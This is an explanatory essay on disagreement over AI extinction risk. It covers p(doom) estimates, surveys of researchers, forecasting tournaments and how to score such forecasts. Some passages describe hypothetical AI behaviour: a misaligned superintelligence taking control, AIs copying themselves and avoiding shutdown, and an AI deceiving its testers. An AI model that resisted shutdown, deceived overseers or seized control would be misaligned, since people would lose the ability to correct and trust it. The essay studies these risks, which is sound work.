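# Reasonable disagreement about AI extinction risk: when an estimate is wrong, and how people who disagree should treat each other

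## What is being estimated, and who disagrees

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it might one day kill everyone. Their main fear is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes people at nearly every task that matters, would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its developers did not intend. Other people who know the technology well find this far-fetched, or worry more about what humans will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. Since about 2023, people have commonly expressed the danger as a probability, with estimates from well under 1% to over 90%.

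Each of these numbers is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10% finds rain about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. A weather forecaster states hundreds of credences a year, and anyone can check whether it rained on roughly a tenth of the 10% days. There is no such record for extinction. The usual way to test forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, but the economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Credences about extinction must still obey the rules of probability, including the easily forgotten rule that no event can be more probable than a broader event that contains it.

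P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It spread among AI researchers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

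### One number, several questions

Hubinger's statement is unusually clear, since it names an event and a time span. Most p(doom) figures lack at least one of the two.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. In ordinary use "doom" is looser, and can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Researchers often speak of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". The phrase exasperated Benthall (2026), who asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them.

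Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive for study can truthfully put the probability of extinction near zero. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, need not kill anyone. Extinction also need not involve a takeover, because terrorists could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. So a low probability of takeover doesn't imply a low probability of extinction, or vice versa.

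The time span matters just as much. Harford reports that AI systems forecasting for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Human estimates also vary with the time span, and some are very high even for short periods. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position.

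Time spans also get changed in retelling. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but a few lines later changed it to "by 2030", which is about four years instead of ten. Shendruk probably confused it with Coxon's phrase, "by the end of the decade". If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four, so the retold claim is roughly two and a half times as strong as Hubinger's. The same week, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report, kept the ten years but credited the estimate to Coxon. At the same constant rate, 10% a decade would grow to about 54% by 2100. But few people who worry about extinction think the rate is constant. Most expect the danger to be concentrated around the years when superintelligence arrives, so converting a person's ten-year estimate into one for the century requires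 knowing when that person expects superintelligence.

Then there is the question of what people will do. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it for good, and that most people could then die. That statement, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes, contains two ifs and no number. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in the same form. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, a podcast, he described what happens *if* developers keep growing AIs by present methods until they are much smarter than people. A p(doom) without conditions has to multiply that judgement by another one, about whether anybody will go ahead:

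p(doom) = P(built without a solution) × P(doom, if built without a solution)

Leaving aside other routes to doom, suppose one person thinks that superintelligence built this way would kill everyone with 95% probability, but gives only a 30% chance that governments let it happen. Her p(doom) is 28.5%. Another person is certain that nobody will stop, but thinks the result would be fatal only 30% of the time, so his p(doom) is 30%. Their estimates are nearly the same, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and whether governments will prevent it. She has good reason to work for a treaty, because her estimate would be much higher without one, while he would think it a waste of time.

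Finally, it can be unclear whose judgement an estimate reflects. Some people report their inside view, which is what their own arguments imply. Others report an all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to what other informed people believe. The same person's two estimates can differ widely. For example, someone who can't think of any plausible way for things to go well may still put the probability of doom well below 100% because so many capable people disagree.

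### How Dario Amodei can hold both 25% and under 5%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given estimates whose meaning depends on which event he had in mind. On 17 September 2025 an interviewer in Washington asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". His earlier wording was no more specific. He told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He did not mention extinction in either answer.

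Buck Shlegeris gave a very different figure in April 2026. He runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. During an online dispute about how people worried about AI treat one another, he wrote that, as far as he can tell, Amodei sincerely puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%.

The two figures can both be right if they describe different events. Amodei's 25% and 75% add up to 100%, so, taken literally, the 25% covers every future that is not really, really good. That includes catastrophic misalignment, but also a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, an engineered pandemic, or a war between powers racing for the lead. As an invented example, the 25% could be made up of 4% for misaligned AI, 9% for permanent dictatorship, 7% for biological or other attacks, and 5% for everything else. Anyone who accepts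 both the 25% and a figure under 5% for misalignment must think that at least 20 of the 25 percentage points come from something else.

Some evidence suggests that Amodei does. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) aims to map several risks. Scott Alexander, a blogger who took part in the April dispute, largely accepted Shlegeris's reading and added that Amodei seems to give a fairly high chance to something like permanent dictatorship. But this is still two people's impression of what he believes, and he may have changed his mind in the seven months between it and the Washington interview.

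We can't tell Amodei's credence in extinction from either number. It can't exceed 25% if extinction counts as things going badly, but it could exceed 5%, since a pandemic might kill everyone without any misaligned AI. Critics who accuse him of gambling on a one-in-four chance that everyone dies have therefore misread him, as have admirers who take the 5% to mean he thinks AI is 95% safe.

### Who has said what

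The table below lists only statements with a traceable origin, recent ones where possible. Three rows come from an older list in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), where Alexander, who writes the blog, gave his own estimate and collected those of others. Two entries come from 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of an argument between Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

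| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | not fixed; he thinks it could come within ten years | Harford, 凤凰网 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | 凤凰网 |
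| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | March 2023 | about 33% | "we die" | none given | Astral Codex Ten |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | by March 2023 | 3% | human extinction, on Alexander's list | none given | Astral Codex Ten |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | by March 2023 | over 90%, as Alexander understood him | human extinction, on Alexander's list | none given | Astral Codex Ten |
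| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | reported September 2026 | refuses: any figure is a wild guess | – | – | Scribner |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | refuses: Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research | – | – | 凤凰网 |

The 2023 rows are the least reliable. Secondhand summaries of later interviews put MacAskill at 10–20% and Alexander nearer 20%, which would mean that their estimates have moved closer together. Yudkowsky's best-known recent statement is the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a conditional and gives no probability. Some circulating figures are attributed to the wrong person. The figure of about 10% that lists of p(doom) values often give for Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was Lex Fridman's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Pichai as saying on Fridman's podcast that the underlying risk is "actually pretty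 high".

Low estimates are harder to find than high ones because most sceptics reject the question rather than give a number. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, is an exception. When he debated the physicist Max Tegmark about superintelligence, Ball put his p(doom) below 0.1% and Tegmark put his above 90%.

Some people who give a number don't mean it as a forecast. Hinton told the BBC that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, though he also said that 1% would be silly. When Huang attacked his figure, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something terrible could really happen. If someone told you that a car had a 10% chance of overturning, you would not get in. On that reading, his 10–20% is a range he would defend, and it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between Hinton at 15% and someone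 else at 12%.

### The groups

The people in these disputes mostly know one another, and the same few institutions come up often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and where Soares is president, worked on the theory of aligning superintelligence long before most AI researchers took the subject seriously. It now argues for an international halt. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, the home of the rationalists, a community that tries to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias. The habit of sharing probability estimates for the end of the world comes from that community.

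Members of effective altruism, a neighbouring movement that MacAskill helped found, try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many concluded that this meant reducing the risk from AI. Their largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and has paid for much of the field of AI safety.

Anthropic has ties to all of these circles. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. The company they set up is a public benefit corporation, a business with a social mission in its charter. It builds some of the most capable AI in the world while warning that such AI may be catastrophic, which its critics at MIRI and elsewhere find hard to forgive.

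Sceptics outside these circles include the "AI as normal technology" school, named after a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its members expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and only as fast as people and organisations adapt. They consider probabilities of extinction too unreliable to guide policy.

The group a person belongs to only loosely predicts their estimate. The estimates in Alexander's 2023 list ranged from 2% to over 90%, though everyone on it was already concerned about AI.

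### Four questions

People arguing about these numbers often treat four separate questions as one. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.1%. Her estimate is wrong if it doesn't match what the evidence supports, or what eventually happens. Calling it unreasonable is a more serious criticism, because careful people are often wrong, but an unreasonable estimate is one that no careful person with the same evidence could hold. Whether she may hold it is a moral question, and the answer could differ for a private citizen and for the head of a company whose product might kill everyone else. People who think she is wrong must still decide whether to argue with her, move their own estimate towards hers, denounce her, or work with her on shared goals.

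Someone can judge a position harshly without judging the person who holds it as harshly. Shlegeris, for example, thinks Amodei's position on misalignment is indefensible on its merits, but also that Amodei has been reasonably honest about it.

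## What surveys and structured debates found

The estimates in the table above answer different questions, so they exaggerate some disagreements and hide others. Several research groups have tried to fix this by asking many people the same question with the same deadline. The answers still range from practically zero to near certainty, and most people keep theirs even after months of argument with the other side.

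### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5%, but many respondents gave much higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

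AI Impacts asked some randomly chosen respondents a narrower question, which was how likely the same outcome was to come about because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice as high. The two medians can't both be right, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have been enough to double the typical estimate.

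The answer format can matter far more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), an institute employee expected a weaker effect on practised forecasters and on experts, because most of the experts already had a considered view. Another commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still lower both groups' estimates a thousandfold.

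The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that worry about extinction is common among machine learning researchers, but they only weakly support any particular estimate of the risk. Also, 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond, so worried researchers may be over-represented or under-represented, and nobody knows which.

### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field wanted to know why experts disagree, and emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), two thirds were academics. Respondents rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew four technical concepts from mainstream machine learning and four from AI safety.

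The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first think of AI as a tool and tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second think of advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Academics and safety researchers differed sharply on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Still, the clusters overlap. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

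The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources, because those things help with most goals, and it is central to the case for worry. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which contradicts the paper's table.) Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining the basic concepts.

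That advice assumes that ignorance causes the scepticism, but scepticism could easily cause the ignorance, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Part of the pattern also comes from the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who naturally know the terms and worry about the risk. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and they knew somewhat less than the others about mainstream machine learning.

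A better test is to give sceptics the arguments and see whether they change their minds.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions that came due within two years. The two groups argued in writing, in mixed teams, and could earn money for persuading others and for predicting what others would say. Alexander (2023) wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that the hope was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to a shared answer.

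The AI experts and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament did not reach a consensus. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. These figures are now dated, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

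Forecasters also disagreed far more than the medians show. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI and extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far below that range. So it would be a mistake to cite the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as if they had agreed on it.

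The size of the gap between the groups depends on how one measures it. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200 to 1. For 2100, the ratio was only 8 to 1, but the difference grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. The difference in percentage points is what matters to someone deciding how much effort to put into preventing extinction.

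Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think four months of argument achieved so little because the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This is easier to get away with when nobody will check the forecasts for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, and made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. Overestimating other people's worry does look like a bias. The difference between the long-run and short-run forecasts is weaker evidence of one, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the century.

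Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations. Everything took longer than expected, replies could take over a week, and one participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their median may therefore reflect that movement's views as much as their expertise.

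### Who was right about the short run

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute compared these answers with the forecasts and found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters badly. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. The experts had put the probability of a gold medal by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Across this result and three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

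This counts in the experts' favour, and it gives a superforecaster whose low estimate rested on slow progress in AI a reason to raise it. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, because experts in other fields had overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

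The most accurate participants also did not agree about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term dangers. The accuracy score is a crude measure here because it combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about carbon capture and nuclear weapons. More importantly, people who were worried about AI and people who were not had made similar short-term forecasts about it, so the outcomes could hardly favour either side.

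The same thing happened in a later survey of forecasts for 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can predict the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, for example, expects human-level AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, partly because he thinks high scores are weaker evidence of progress towards it than Lifland does.

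### Eight weeks on a single question

When the institute published the results in July 2023, some readers thought the tournament had not been a fair test. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other topics, was not enough time to absorb them. The institute had already run a second study in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only one topic. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

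Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. In the tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% and had argued their case well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

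The sceptics read introductions to AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
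|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something closer to an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

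Ignorance of the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for these people's scepticism, even if it explains some of the scepticism among Field's respondents. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But the sceptics left out the argument that the concerned participants had put first, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treats a different outcome as the default and asks the other to prove that the long chain of events needed to avoid it will happen.

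The study doesn't show how common either view is, since the organisers chose people because they disagreed. It also provides little evidence about the highest estimates, because the sceptics weren't arguing with anyone whose estimate was as high as Yudkowsky's. The typical concerned participant ended at 20%, and nobody ended above 55%.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

Much of the eight weeks went into looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The rest follows from a rule of probability, where C is the event and U the catastrophe:

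P(U) = P(C) × P(U, if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U, if C doesn't happen)

Someone's estimate today must be the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her mind. If her estimate is 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So sceptics weren't necessarily closed-minded when they expected most of the questions to make no difference to them.

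The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the case of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Estimate now | Chance of the finding | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
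|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reports the finding, the gap grows to about 30.3 points, because Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly does. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Combining their two forecasts gives the finding a chance of about 22%, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is

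0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than today. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, answering the question would reduce the disagreement by 5.35%.

Answering the most useful question would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because concerned people would become less worried if nothing happened. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Several events together might change people's estimates more than any one of them. Nobody asked about combinations, so the study doesn't rule out that the next few years will settle much more than 5% of the dispute.

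Some popular topics did not matter at all to the typical participant, including whether American economic growth averages 4% a year until 2030 and whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue. Whether the world economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 did matter to many. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since AI that produces so much wealth might be AI that people have learned to control.

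For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said these researchers think so differently that a change in their views would be no reason to change one's own. A change of mind among other superforecasters would move the sceptics and, to a lesser degree, the concerned. When people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something, so this pattern need not be tribalism, but it does mean that news which persuades one side may not persuade the other.

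### The same fears on a different schedule

The sceptics, too, expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three of the eleven sceptics said never. The sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and society to hold back some powerful systems because they were dangerous or cost too much.

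The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

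(Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) Over the whole millennium the groups almost agree, at 40% and 30%. The concerned participants think most of the risk comes before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the later rows are best read as descriptions of people's attitudes. They do show that someone can give a very low number for extinction by 2100 and still be worried about AI. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

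A participant later complained that people routinely misread the study for this reason. The participant argued that the low figures were about literal extinction, and that many of the supposed sceptics were very sympathetic to the idea that AI is the most important issue. The participant's own p(doom) was 20–30%, with less than 5% for literal extinction. The participant guessed that the sceptics would give higher numbers today, since the study ended just after GPT-4 came out.

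The complaint is partly right. The question covered the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but it left out a future in which AIs take power permanently and let people live. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition captured only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes worth worrying about. The institute replied that it had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of that at 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. So the strict definition accounts for some of the gap, but the two groups still differ about thirtyfold on an event that would kill billions. The organisers found no satisfactory way to define a bloodless takeover, so we don't know whether the two sides are closer on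 that.

The remaining difference seems to be in how people think about the future in general. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned start from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics consider a bad way to predict anything.

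A commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on every subject or only on AI, since trusting them only on AI would look like special pleading. Another suggested a more innocent explanation, that people who expect a break with history have to argue from theory because they can't point to precedents. The study covered only AI, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

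## In what sense a probability of extinction can be wrong

Argument changed few minds in these studies, and waiting to see what happens may not show who estimated the risk well, because someone can be right about the outcome and still have estimated the risk badly. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, announces that he has a 1% chance of dying, and pulls the trigger. He survives, as he expected, but his estimate was far too low. Anyone who saw him load the gun could have told him that the chance was about 1 in 6. If he also gave himself a 3% chance of dying from a bullet wound, his two estimates would contradict each other, since dying from a bullet wound is one way of dying.

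An estimate of extinction risk can be wrong in three senses. The outcome the person thought more likely may not happen, the estimate may have had poor support when the person made it, or it may be incoherent, meaning inconsistent with the person's other beliefs.

An outcome by itself can refute a probability only if the probability was 0% or 100%. Someone who says 30% has allowed for both extinction and survival. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against using p(doom) at all, emphasizes this and reports that the investor Marc Andreessen puts his p(doom) at 0%, which extinction would refute. An outcome can also refute a prediction stated without a probability. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This failed prediction is a reason to trust his forecasts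 less, but Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Incoherence is easier to find because we don't have to wait for the outcome. But checking for it is a weak test, since an estimate of 0.1% and an estimate of 95% can each be part of a consistent set of beliefs. Most serious criticism of an estimate is therefore about how well the evidence supports it. Whether the evidence supports only one number or a range is a further question.

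### How to score a forecaster

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. A forecast about a single event can't be checked this way, but a long record of forecasts, such as a weather forecaster's, can. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. As the Cosmos Institute points out, calibration is a property of a person's forecasts as a whole, not of any single one.

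Calibration isn't enough for a good forecaster. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The logarithmic score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened:

score = ln(probability given to what happened)

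The best possible score is 0. If it rains, a forecaster who said 90% scores −0.11, one who said 50% scores −0.69, and one who said 10% scores −2.30. One who said 0% scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can make up for. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q should expect a score of p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p, so exaggerating lowers the expected score.

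### Two forecasters and one extinction

Suppose forecaster A gives a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2035, and forecaster B gives 20%.

| | A's score (0.1%) | B's score (20%) | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | −0.001 | −0.223 | A, by 0.22 |
| AI kills everyone | −6.91 | −1.61 | B, by 5.30 |

If the chance really is 20%, B should expect to beat A by about 0.88, because the large gain in the bottom row outweighs the more likely but small loss in the top one. But nobody would be alive to record the bottom row, so A does better on every score that anyone can calculate, and someone who said 0% would do better still. B also can't make up the loss over many rounds, as a weather forecaster could, because extinction happens at most once.

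Survival is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. A thought survival 99.9% likely and B thought it 80% likely, so reaching 2035 shifts the odds towards A by

0.999 / 0.8 ≈ 1.25

Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now trust them about 56 to 44 in A's favor. If both give the same figures for another period of the same length, that person's estimate falls from about 10% to about 9%. Reaching 95% confidence in A would require humanity to survive fourteen such periods in a row, which is more than a century. If B is right, the chance of surviving that long is about 4%.

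Waiting to see what happens is therefore a poor way to settle the disagreement, because extinction would support B's estimate too late to be of use, and survival would be only weak evidence for A's. Waiting is a better test of very high estimates with close deadlines. Had B said 90%, survival would have shifted the odds tenfold towards A, and someone who had trusted both equally would now favour A by 91 to 9. Waiting hardly helps to decide between low estimates, since survival favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only 1.009.

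Even these figures overstate how well the method works, because they treat every period as equally dangerous. Uneventful years are only weak evidence against people who expect the danger to arrive only with superintelligence. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. A cautious doctor has to start warning before the dose becomes dangerous, so some of the warnings will look like false alarms. But any doctor who is simply wrong about the drug can give the same excuse. A doctor who wants to be believed at higher doses should say in advance which dose, if it turned out to be harmless, would show that the doctor was wrong.

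### Earlier events as a substitute

An event that comes before extinction can help to decide between two forecasters if they give it different probabilities. Blake, the sceptic from the eight-week study, gave a 15% chance that AIs would be found able to copy themselves and avoid being switched off in the wild. Yael, the concerned participant, gave 31.5%. If AIs are found able to do this, the odds shift towards Yael by a factor of 2.1. If not, they shift towards Blake by a factor of 1.24, almost exactly as much as survival to 2035 favours A over B. The test ends in 2030, and people will be able to check the result either way.

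Good tests of this kind are rare, because worried and unworried people often make similar short-term forecasts, as they did in the 2022 tournament. A correct forecast of an early event also supports an extinction estimate only if the same reasoning produced both. The Cosmos Institute contrasts this with COVID, when epidemiologists could put hospital data into models and test those models against actual deaths. There is no comparable model for deriving a 15% chance of extinction from an observation like "this AI deceived its testers".

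The wording of the question can also spoil the test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

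### The case that these numbers are too unreliable for policy

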